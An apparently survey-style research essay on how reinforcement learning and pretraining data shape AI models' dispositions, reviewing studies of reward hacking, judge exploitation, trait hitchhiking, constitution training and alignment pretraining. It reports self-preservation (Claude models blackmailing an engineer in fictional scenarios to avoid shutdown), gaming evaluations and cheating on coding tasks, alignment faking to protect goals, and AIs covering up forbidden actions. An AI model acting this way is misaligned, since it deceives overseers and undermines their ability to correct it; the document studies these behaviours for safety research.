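Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from early in mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, whichever checkpoint had written the answers. It gained 4.5 points against 0.6 with the earlier checkpoint's answers, and 13.7 against 2.9 with its own. Two models can therefore learn different amounts from identical rollouts, and counting behaviours in those rollouts would not reveal the difference.

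### Forecasting habits and preferences

The same problems arise when developers want to predict a model's behavior instead of its accuracy. Reflection AI wanted Beam to decline factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. The judge gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so declining has the higher expected score whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being right.

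The starting model almost never declined to answer, so Reflection AI first added supervised examples, two thirds of which showed the model declining. It then sampled 16 answers to each candidate question and scored them with the reward it planned to use. It discarded questions on which every answer scored the same, and kept difficult questions only if the model declined at least once. This is close to the first three steps of the forecasting procedure, but Reflection AI used the measurements to choose training questions.

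The wrong labels can also reverse a forecast on this task. If the model declines a kind of question 10% of the time and is right 20% of the time when it answers, its average reward is 0.23.

| Label | Frequency | Average reward | Frequency × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 18% | 1 | +0.139 |
| Wrong answer | 72% | 0 | −0.166 |
| Declines | 10% | 0.5 | +0.027 |
| Any answer | 90% | 0.2 | −0.027 |

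The forecast depends on how the samples are labelled. If the labels separate correct answers from wrong ones, the forecast is that correct answers will increase fastest. If they record only whether the model answered or declined, the forecast is that it will decline more often. A model can decline any question, but it can't reliably answer one correctly without the relevant fact. Reflection AI's results fit the second forecast, since training reduced wrong answers without producing more right ones. Before reinforcement learning, when the model reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions that it declined when it reasoned briefly. Afterwards, the figure was 12%.

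The reward can also mislabel behaviour. An earlier version of the reward had five levels and scored a confident correct answer higher than a hedged one. The model learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. A forecast based on the judge's labels would have counted this as better calibration.

As with accuracy, two starting models can get similar scores and then improve at different rates. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its supervised chat examples to be shorter and less formulaic. Before reinforcement learning, a judge preferred the model's answers equally often with either set of examples, but the model trained on the rewritten ones improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning.

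Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, avoid sampling the starting model alone by using models that have already gone through reinforcement learning with other rewards. Their method rests on a known result about training with a drift penalty of weight β. The best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The change in a response's log probability is therefore proportional to its reward, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a new reward is half helpfulness and half correctness, a developer who already has a model trained on each can average the two models' changes without training a third. Hamidieh and colleagues find that the method can also approximate rewards that are not exact combinations of the old ones, because models trained on different rewards often change in similar ways. But the method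 requires training the first models, and the formula describes the best possible model, which a real run may not reach.

Forecasts made for each kind of prompt can also miss habits that spread from one kind to another. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model kept its two reasoning styles separate, but a habit did spread in Beam. Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI had to add penalties to the reward for conversations to reduce these questions.

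## Why reward can leave a model's motives undetermined

Unlike verification and backtracking, many dispositions don't affect whether a model reaches the right answer. A model might write a correct program because it tends to help the user or because it tends to do whatever scores well, and the program passes the tests either way. Findings about reasoning habits therefore apply to a disposition only to the extent that it changes the reward.

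### How a disposition relates to reward

A disposition can raise the reward, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the scoring rule. A model's willingness to admit that it doesn't know something is one example. Reflection AI's reward favoured declining to answer a factual question whenever the model was probably wrong. If only correct answers score, declining lowers the reward, because even a guess is sometimes right. Under that rule, answering and admitting that the answer is a guess scores the same as answering without the admission.

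When a disposition raises reward, the starting model mainly affects how soon it spreads or, if the disposition is extremely rare, whether it spreads at all. Reflection AI found that how often a model showed a behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict how often it did so afterwards, but that training could change this frequency dramatically. Predictions improved when the developers also considered the behaviour's advantage under the reward. For each principle they wanted the model to follow, they used the variation in its score within a group of rollouts to predict how much that score would rise. They fitted a single constant on one run, and across 318 training runs the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

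When a disposition doesn't affect reward, the model should largely keep it through reinforcement learning. Geodesic gives the example of an AI that can complete a coding task while feeling happy or distressed. One variant can still come to dominate by chance, or because common behaviours tend to become more common. Geodesic proposes testing this directly by teaching a model a harmless quirk, such as calling bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and measuring how the quirk's frequency after reinforcement learning depends on its frequency before.

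When a disposition costs reward, the starting model can delay its loss but, in the simple equations for competing behaviours, can't prevent it.

### Traits that spread by association

It is hard to know in advance that a trait is reward-neutral. A scoring rule may never mention the trait and still favour it, if answers with the trait happen to score better. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call this hitchhiking. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), they describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that an observer can read off the answer itself, the equation is

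change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose the reward depends only on correctness, and 30% of a model's answers to a problem sound confident. The confident answers are right 60% of the time and the others 40% of the time, so the average reward is 0.46. If each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the share of confident answers grows in proportion to the covariance between confidence and reward, which is 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.46), or 0.042. This is the frequency times advantage from the forecasting procedure.

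Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Traits became more common if they went along with good answers and rarer if they went along with bad ones, while a trait that no answer showed could not change. They then trained a Qwen model with 500 million parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic in which a user suggests an answer. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions influenced the model over 100 updates. But calculating ω requires the model after each update, so the equation explains past changes and doesn't by itself forecast the whole run.

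When another model does the scoring, it can introduce a correlation that no developer chose. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a judge's hidden trait can pass to the model it scores. The researchers scored each answer with two judges and split the reward into the judges' average and half the difference between them. Training on the average alone still taught the model the required format but no longer passed on the trait. The difference between the judges made up only a few per cent of the variation in reward. A developer who reads the judge's instructions could therefore wrongly conclude that a trait is reward-neutral.

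### When good behaviour costs reward

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when reward directly opposes a disposition the model has learned. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. This training combined synthetic documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning with a judge. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

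In one experiment, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without the constitution training, its rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 updates. The models with constitution training reached 60% by then, and after 120 updates their rate had risen to about the same as the original model's. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some other prompts held the rate to 65% after 120 updates. The rate rose about as slowly in models trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so the delay doesn't seem to come from that rule in particular.

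The constitution also changed how the models explained their harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, the models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers.

Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution to test whether motives matter. One gave only the rules, another said the model must follow them because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived them from American interests. Before training with the opposing reward, models trained on the last two versions gave the matching reason when asked to explain their choices. But after that training, models from all three versions gave harmful answers at similar rates. National interest is an odd motive for honesty, and a more natural one might withstand the opposing reward better.

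Some of the constitution's effects survived where the new reward didn't directly oppose them. After training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models learned to cheat on similar tasks, but still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks. After the training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before. Yet the preference for America they had been taught often weakened, although it had no obvious connection to either reward.

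### Two motives that earn the same reward

A reward for completing tasks may not distinguish between motives. Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model in which an AI's behaviour comes from a mixture of three "cognitive patterns", meaning competing drives or motives. The ineffective pattern usually fails. The aligned pattern usually succeeds, both in training and elsewhere. The misaligned pattern succeeds just as often in training but usually fails at the intended task elsewhere.

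Each pattern earns a fixed average reward in training, so the equations for competing behaviours also apply to patterns. Whichever of the two successful patterns starts out more common grows relative to the other (Proposition 2.1). For example, suppose the successful patterns complete 90% of training tasks and the ineffective one 10%, while the misaligned pattern completes 10% of tasks outside training. The table shows two runs when the ineffective pattern's share has fallen from 90% to 1%.

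| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned share at the start | 6% | 4% |
| Misaligned share at the start | 4% | 6% |
| Aligned share after training | 91% | 8% |
| Misaligned share after training | 8% | 91% |
| Success in training | 89% | 89% |
| Success elsewhere | 83% | 16% |

The two runs have identical rewards throughout training, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by watching the reward. Yet a change of two percentage points in the starting model determines how the finished model behaves in new situations.

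Geodesic offers this as an aid to intuition and stresses that it doesn't prove anything about language models. The exact tie is a strong assumption. If a deceptive motive occasionally makes the model misbehave during training, the model gets slightly less reward than it would with an honest motive, and even a small difference can matter over a long training run. An imperfect reward could equally well favour the misaligned pattern.

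### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which training on one set of tasks ruins performance on another. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of multiple-choice science questions. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then wrote answers for two characters, starting each answer with the character's name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse.

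The researchers first gave Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, supervised training on 1,500 answers, half from Alice and half from Bob. The model then answered as each character about half of the time under either label. Next, they applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. After this, the model answered as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

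If the model had simply gone from being Alice half the time to all the time, its accuracy under label A should have doubled. The researchers attribute the smaller rise to measuring accuracy with the model's most likely next token, a method that exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary tests with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The questions were the same, so the model had not forgotten any science. Reward under label A favoured Alice, which also made the model refuse under label B, because supervised training had tied Alice's two behaviours together. The same thing happened with larger models, with two different sets of questions in place of the labels, and with characters who reasoned in different languages instead of having different names. The separation was less clean in the last case, where after training under label B the model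 occasionally went back to English and answered correctly under label A.

Alice and Bob don't earn equal rewards under label A, so this experiment doesn't test Geodesic's tie. Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes closer. They labelled questions with years and created three characters, each of whom answers questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. The 2024 character made up 80% of the supervised data, the 2025 character 15% and the 2026 character 5%. When they then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, the 2025 and 2026 characters did equally well, but the 2025 character ended up giving 81% of answers. Its share was three times the 2026 character's before this training and at least four times afterwards, as amplification predicts. Further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 character dominant, and accuracy on questions labelled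 2027 was zero throughout.

These experiments prove that reinforcement learning can improve a model on its training tasks while making it worse at other tasks it can do. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers themselves created the link between the behaviours. No character answered questions under both labels, so the model had no example of the behaviour a developer would want. Starting each answer with a name also makes it unusually easy for training to select a character, since it only has to change one early choice. Neither Alice nor Bob has a motive in any rich sense. Barzdukas and colleagues varied the tasks, characters and labels one at a time, but found it hard to make all of them realistic at once.

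### The case for shaping motives

If reward leaves motives undetermined, developers might be able to choose them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues for trying this. According to the essay, a model in reinforcement learning explores not just what to do, but also why to do it and how to see itself while doing it. In a simulated negotiation, for example, cooperation, flattery and subtle coercion might all close the deal on the same terms. Favouring one motive over another need not lower the reward, so training should put less pressure on the model to undo that choice than it would if the developer had blocked a high-scoring action.

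The essay also suggests that a model might keep good motives even while training rewards harmful or power-seeking actions. Khursheed and colleagues' results make this look difficult, at least with their methods. The essay acknowledges that existing experiments don't cleanly separate the effects of motives from those of actions.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a special case of the behavioral selection model, an account of where an AI's motives come from. In this account, many patterns of computation influence what an AI does, and a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Very different motives can gain influence this way. An AI might pursue reward for its own sake, cooperate during training to gain power later, or have a collection of narrow habits that together score well. The motive a developer intended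 can do worse than any of these if the reward is flawed, for example if a faulty test accepts only a hard-coded answer.

The starting model then works like a prior in statistics. It matters most when several motives earn about the same reward or when training stops before selection has finished. Developers select again when they test the trained model and decide whether to release it. This can remove a model that openly pursues reward, but may miss one that behaves well in order to be released.

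According to Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. If so, the characters in the pretraining data would affect which motives are available to later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects of such data weaken but persist through later training.

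### Objections

Long training may build motives that the starting model never had. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random initial weights have learned to play chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character to copy. They expect that much more post-training will create more opportunities for such motives to form. But they didn't notice their account becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

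They also describe an intermediate possibility. If training rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters did. Geodesic's toy model can't represent this, because it starts with a fixed list of motives and only changes the share of each.

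Stated motives may also have little to do with what a model does. Khursheed and colleagues' models gave the reasons they had learned, but broke the rules at similar rates. The experiment doesn't show whether the reasons never influenced the models' behaviour, or whether they did but the reward overwhelmed them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* raises a related worry, that a model could learn to describe its intentions as good while something else drives its actions. Training that seems to shape a model's motives might then shape only how the model describes them.

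A more basic objection is that motives may be the wrong way to describe what a model has learned. People readily read intentions into behaviour, and a model might instead have many separate habits, each tied to a particular kind of situation. Labels such as "aligned" and "misaligned" would then be too coarse to predict much. One test is whether a few stable preferences can predict the model's choices in new situations.

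### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026) ran such a test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small neural networks that navigate mazes. Each agent earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. This reward doesn't determine the agent's goal, since an agent that seeks red things does as well as one that seeks crosses. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 96 went through a second stage of training with a red or black object. Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tried all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training.

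The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used for fitting. Agents usually followed shape more than colour, probably because of how this type of network processes images. The architecture can therefore also help determine the motives that the reward leaves open. Values from the first stage often persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward.

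Brown and Young predict these preferences from an agent's training alone by assigning a value to each colour and shape and simulating how training changes it. In the simplest version, each stage raises the values of the rewarded object's colour and shape equally until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose the total is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on red crosses gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next stage rewards black crosses, cross already contributes 2, so training adds only 1 each to cross and black, leaving cross at 3, red at 2 and black at 1. The agent would then prefer red crosses, worth 5, to black crosses, worth 4, even though it trained on black crosses more recently.

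The full method also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect another. It has 57 parameters, which the researchers fitted across 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. Even when they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that used only the last stage did worse. But a version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method, so in most cases what an agent had trained on mattered more than when.

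This is good evidence that, in a simple setting, training history can predict preferences and preferences are a useful unit of analysis. The agents had no pretraining on text and at most two stages of training. The researchers trained only one agent for each sequence of stages. A language model learns from much more varied data, and there is no known list of features, such as red and cross, for describing its possible motives.

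Geodesic Research says in its agenda that the field has not yet seriously tested how far a language model with a good starting point can resist misalignment during later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues tested part of this question on a 20-billion-parameter model. Geodesic plans to study it mostly on a 120-billion-parameter model, first preparing the model with mid-training and supervised examples, then training it as an agent with reinforcement learning.

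## Training data meant to make good dispositions survive reinforcement learning

Geodesic's plan follows earlier attempts to give models good dispositions through pretraining or mid-training data. Two of the most carefully controlled attempts stop before reinforcement learning. They show how the data changes a starting model and whether the change survives further supervised training. But a model that keeps its dispositions through supervised training on chat transcripts could still lose them when reinforcement learning rewards it for results. Only a few experiments include reinforcement learning, and their results depend a good deal on whether the reward favoured the disposition, ignored it or opposed it.

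### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to research papers on deceptive models. If most of this text describes AIs behaving badly, a model acting as an AI assistant may behave badly too. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this idea by varying only the text about AI. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on another 50 billion. One model got ordinary data. For a second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most of the text about AI from the same data. A third got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of its training tokens.

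To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action always has some practical attraction, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators.

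Language models wrote the synthetic documents from the same questions, producing about 2,800 news stories, research papers, film plots and other texts for each of the 2,671 questions in the "article" set. In each document, an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and the text explains why it avoids the alternative. The researchers made no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbook material. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

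| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore worked much better than removing text about AI. One reason may be that many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered data had hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

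The ordinary model's 45% may mean only that it had no strong preference. The researchers averaged over both orders of the two options, so a model that chose at random would score 50%. The 9% reflects a strong preference, and the textbook results show that it extends beyond the situations in the documents. But the textbook questions had the same format and the same author, and choosing between two written options is much easier than noticing a problem in the middle of a task. The researchers acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tests of agents.

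All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised training on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 270,000 pairs of responses. DPO makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The pairs are fixed in advance, so the model never gets a score for its own attempts. After this training, when a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

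This is good evidence that the effect outlasts supervised and preference training. The study did not include reinforcement learning on outcomes, so it does not show how rewards that favour, ignore or punish the disposition would affect it. About a tenth of the preference pairs concerned safety, but they mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for toxic text, rather than an AI's own deception or power-seeking. The researchers think this mismatch explains why post-training slightly increased misaligned choices in the model trained with the added documents.

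Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. The researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout training and about ten times as many synthetic tokens. Adding the documents late also reduced general ability less. The average score on seven tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 47% with late documents and 45% with documents throughout. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of two points could be noise.

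### An assistant's voice from the start of pretraining

A later study, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), found that timing matters much more. It inserted an assistant's comments into ordinary web pages instead of adding separate documents about AIs. It used about 10% of the pages, consisting of every page that a classifier rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. A Qwen model added a comment at a random point in each. The comments are in the first person and judge the preceding text by a written constitution. They average 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training data. A special marker precedes each comment and later introduces the assistant's replies in chat.

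The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in mid-training. Post-training was entirely supervised and used 300,000 single-turn conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The same Qwen model wrote the answers in the voice of the comments. As in *Alignment Pretraining*, there was no outcome reward that could strengthen or weaken the disposition.

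Minder and colleagues tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. The model with early comments chose the risky, misaligned option about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, and about 18 points less often than a model with no comments. Late comments gave no benefit on this test. With 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, these gaps were only about 4 and 2 points, so small experiments could easily miss the effect. Late comments did help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests, and were at least as effective as early comments.

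Late training worked in one study and not in the other, perhaps because the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described the situations in at least half of its test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues' comments never dealt with the dilemmas. Late data may be enough to teach a model how an AI behaves in familiar situations, while broader values take longer to form. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different models, data and post-training.

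The early comments improved choices in the dilemmas only if post-training used answers in the same voice. Most of the advantage disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers to the same prompts. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character that pretraining created. To check that the values came from pretraining, they removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article, at 21% of its rate after full post-training, while a model without comments never cited it.

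Later training can weaken this connection. After supervised training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model followed the constitution less well and made worse choices in the dilemmas, although the versions with early comments still did better than the others. On one jailbreak test, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage. When the researchers disabled the internal signal that makes a model refuse requests, all the models became easy to jailbreak. Those with early comments still had the best scores on values, so values seem harder to remove than refusals. Minder and colleagues call survival under reinforcement learning an open problem.

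Other dispositions have faded much faster. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with concern for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-following examples, which neither encouraged nor discouraged compassion.

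The initial comparison favours the documents, because they supplied 5.12 million tokens, while the answers supplied only 0.19 million. The same Gemini model also wrote the documents and graded the test. The loss is still a warning that a small amount of later training can erase a disposition. A large amount doesn't always do so. In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training used about eight times as many tokens as the late documents, and most of the documents' effect survived. Part of the difference may be that this post-training included some safety data, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh's instruction examples did not.

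### Reinforcement learning that favours the disposition

Anthropic tested whether such effects last through reinforcement learning while trying to fix a problem in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, so when Claude had to act as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story would behave. In keeping with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

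To change these expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories did not involve blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI thought and felt as it set boundaries or stayed calm. After a short round of generic chat training, the largest set of documents and stories had reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

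Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also made supervised examples more effective. The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient set contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. It matched the results of a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and did better on a broader behavioural assessment.

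Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of good behaviour, then gave the models identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could learn different values depending on which specification their documents discussed.

To test whether good dispositions survive reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic supervised training. The other three had also trained on the constitution documents, followed by either generic examples, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments designed to make the model harmless, so the reward favoured the disposition being tested. Anthropic's *Teaching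 Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively admirable behaviour.

If the reward acts directly on the tested behaviour, the simple equations for competing behaviours predict instead that a head start will almost disappear. Suppose one model behaves well 35% of the time and another 81%, as in the blackmail results, and that good behaviour scores 1 and bad behaviour 0. After 10 units of training time, the models would behave well 93% and 95% of the time. Either Anthropic's run was too short for the models to converge, or its reward affected the tested behaviour only indirectly. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers deliberately kept the blackmail scenarios unlike the training environments. If so, good starting data would matter most in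 situations that reinforcement learning doesn't cover.

Anthropic now uses these methods in its products. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases in the original test, but Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so. However, Anthropic changed its documents, conversations and reinforcement learning at the same time, and it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Opus 4.5 wasn't trained on such scenarios and also never resorted to blackmail. That result is more impressive, but it still doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

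Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Geodesic Research objects that the study does not imitate such environments and gives too little detail for others to replicate it.

Seven months after that work, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is about alignment training in general and isn't based on an experiment with synthetic documents, but Lindsey can see how Anthropic's training works in practice. Kutasov and colleagues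 had noticed a related problem. After training on the constitution, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

### Reward for correct answers only

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming doesn't reward good character. OpenAI tested this case in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), using the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (roughly 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and the third on neither. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training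 so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents.

The reward was therefore designed not to depend on the disposition. After reinforcement learning, the three versions still ranked as expected on the two-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, and the version trained on the aligned documents did best. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions scored much higher than the original models, so they had less room to improve.

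The effect of the documents' content largely disappeared in more realistic tests. OpenAI used seven chat tests on topics such as deception, sabotage of oversight and compliance with the company's rules for its models. On five of them, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The version trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On all seven tests, both versions did at least as well as the one trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment may have made the topic more prominent for the model, however the AIs in them behaved.

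Tests of the models as agents showed no clear difference between the three versions either. They included tests for secret rule-breaking and coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The version with aligned documents did best on some tests and worst on another, and the averages did not differ significantly.

Reinforcement learning may not have erased the disposition, since the gap on the familiar questions remained afterwards. More likely, the documents had taught the model how AIs behave in a certain kind of written scenario, and this didn't carry over to chat or coding. OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning changed the chat and agent results more than the documents did. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during training, although the reward didn't target these behaviours. Good behaviour in chat may have spread by association with correct answers,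 as in Soubki and colleagues' account of hitchhiking traits, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

The results are preliminary, because the researchers used only one collection of documents and say that 340 million tokens may be too few. They also say that documents about AI safety could make a model better at recognising tests, so that it behaves well only when a situation looks like one. If so, this would also affect the studies with positive results.

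### Training that pushes the other way

Developers most need a disposition to be robust when later training works against it. Among tests in which the reward punished the disposition, Khursheed and colleagues' experiment is the clearest. Their constitution training slowed the spread of harmful answers but didn't prevent it.

*Alignment Pretraining* also tests whether the documents about aligned AIs limit emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. This test uses supervised examples instead of reward. The researchers report that the documents did not limit the spread of bad behaviour, although the documents' effect did survive further training on harmless material. A disposition can therefore withstand training on other material and still not protect a model against examples that directly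 contradict it.

Geodesic Research cites degradation in replications of alignment pretraining as a reason to look for a sturdier starting model. It suspects that long reinforcement learning on agent tasks is a major cause of misalignment, because such training can reward flattery, unauthorised actions and work that only appears successful. The group wants to find combinations of mid-training and supervised data that make a model less likely to try misaligned ways of thinking, and less likely to learn them when they are rewarded. It also wants any that the model does learn to stay confined to the training tasks and not make it broadly misaligned.

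Researchers need separate tests for whether training data makes a model less likely to try cheating and whether it makes the model slower to learn to cheat. A model that rarely tries to cheat might still learn to do so as quickly as any other once an attempt succeeds. To test resistance to learning, researchers would have to start with models that cheat equally often and compare how quickly they change under the same reward.

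Geodesic considers its main test model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, roughly as capable as o4-mini. The group has moved away from pretraining models from scratch, partly because mid-training worked well enough in *Alignment Pretraining* and partly because leading companies told it that mid-training methods would be easier to adopt. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that this choice could make some values harder to instil. The tests were just beginning when Geodesic wrote the agenda, which reports no results.

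Another problem, raised in a reader's comment on the agenda, is that researchers can build flawed rewards only from flaws they have thought of. The most dangerous flaws may involve situations nobody anticipated, and a starting model could pass every planned test and still fail in one of those situations.

Geodesic's main argument for acting before reinforcement learning is that misalignment may be hard to remove afterwards, particularly if an advanced model tries to protect its goals. *Alignment Pretraining* makes a similar case. A model might pick up an unintended goal early in post-training, realise that it is in training, and pretend to be aligned so that later updates don't change the goal. A model that started close to the intended values might never form such a goal. Good starting data could then be worthwhile even if it didn't change final scores on ordinary tests. The researchers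 present this as a possibility for future work and have no experiment that supports it.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

Developers can also leave the starting model as it is and change the reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated difficult conversations that call for them in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for judging the response. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was the usual mix. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the usual mix.

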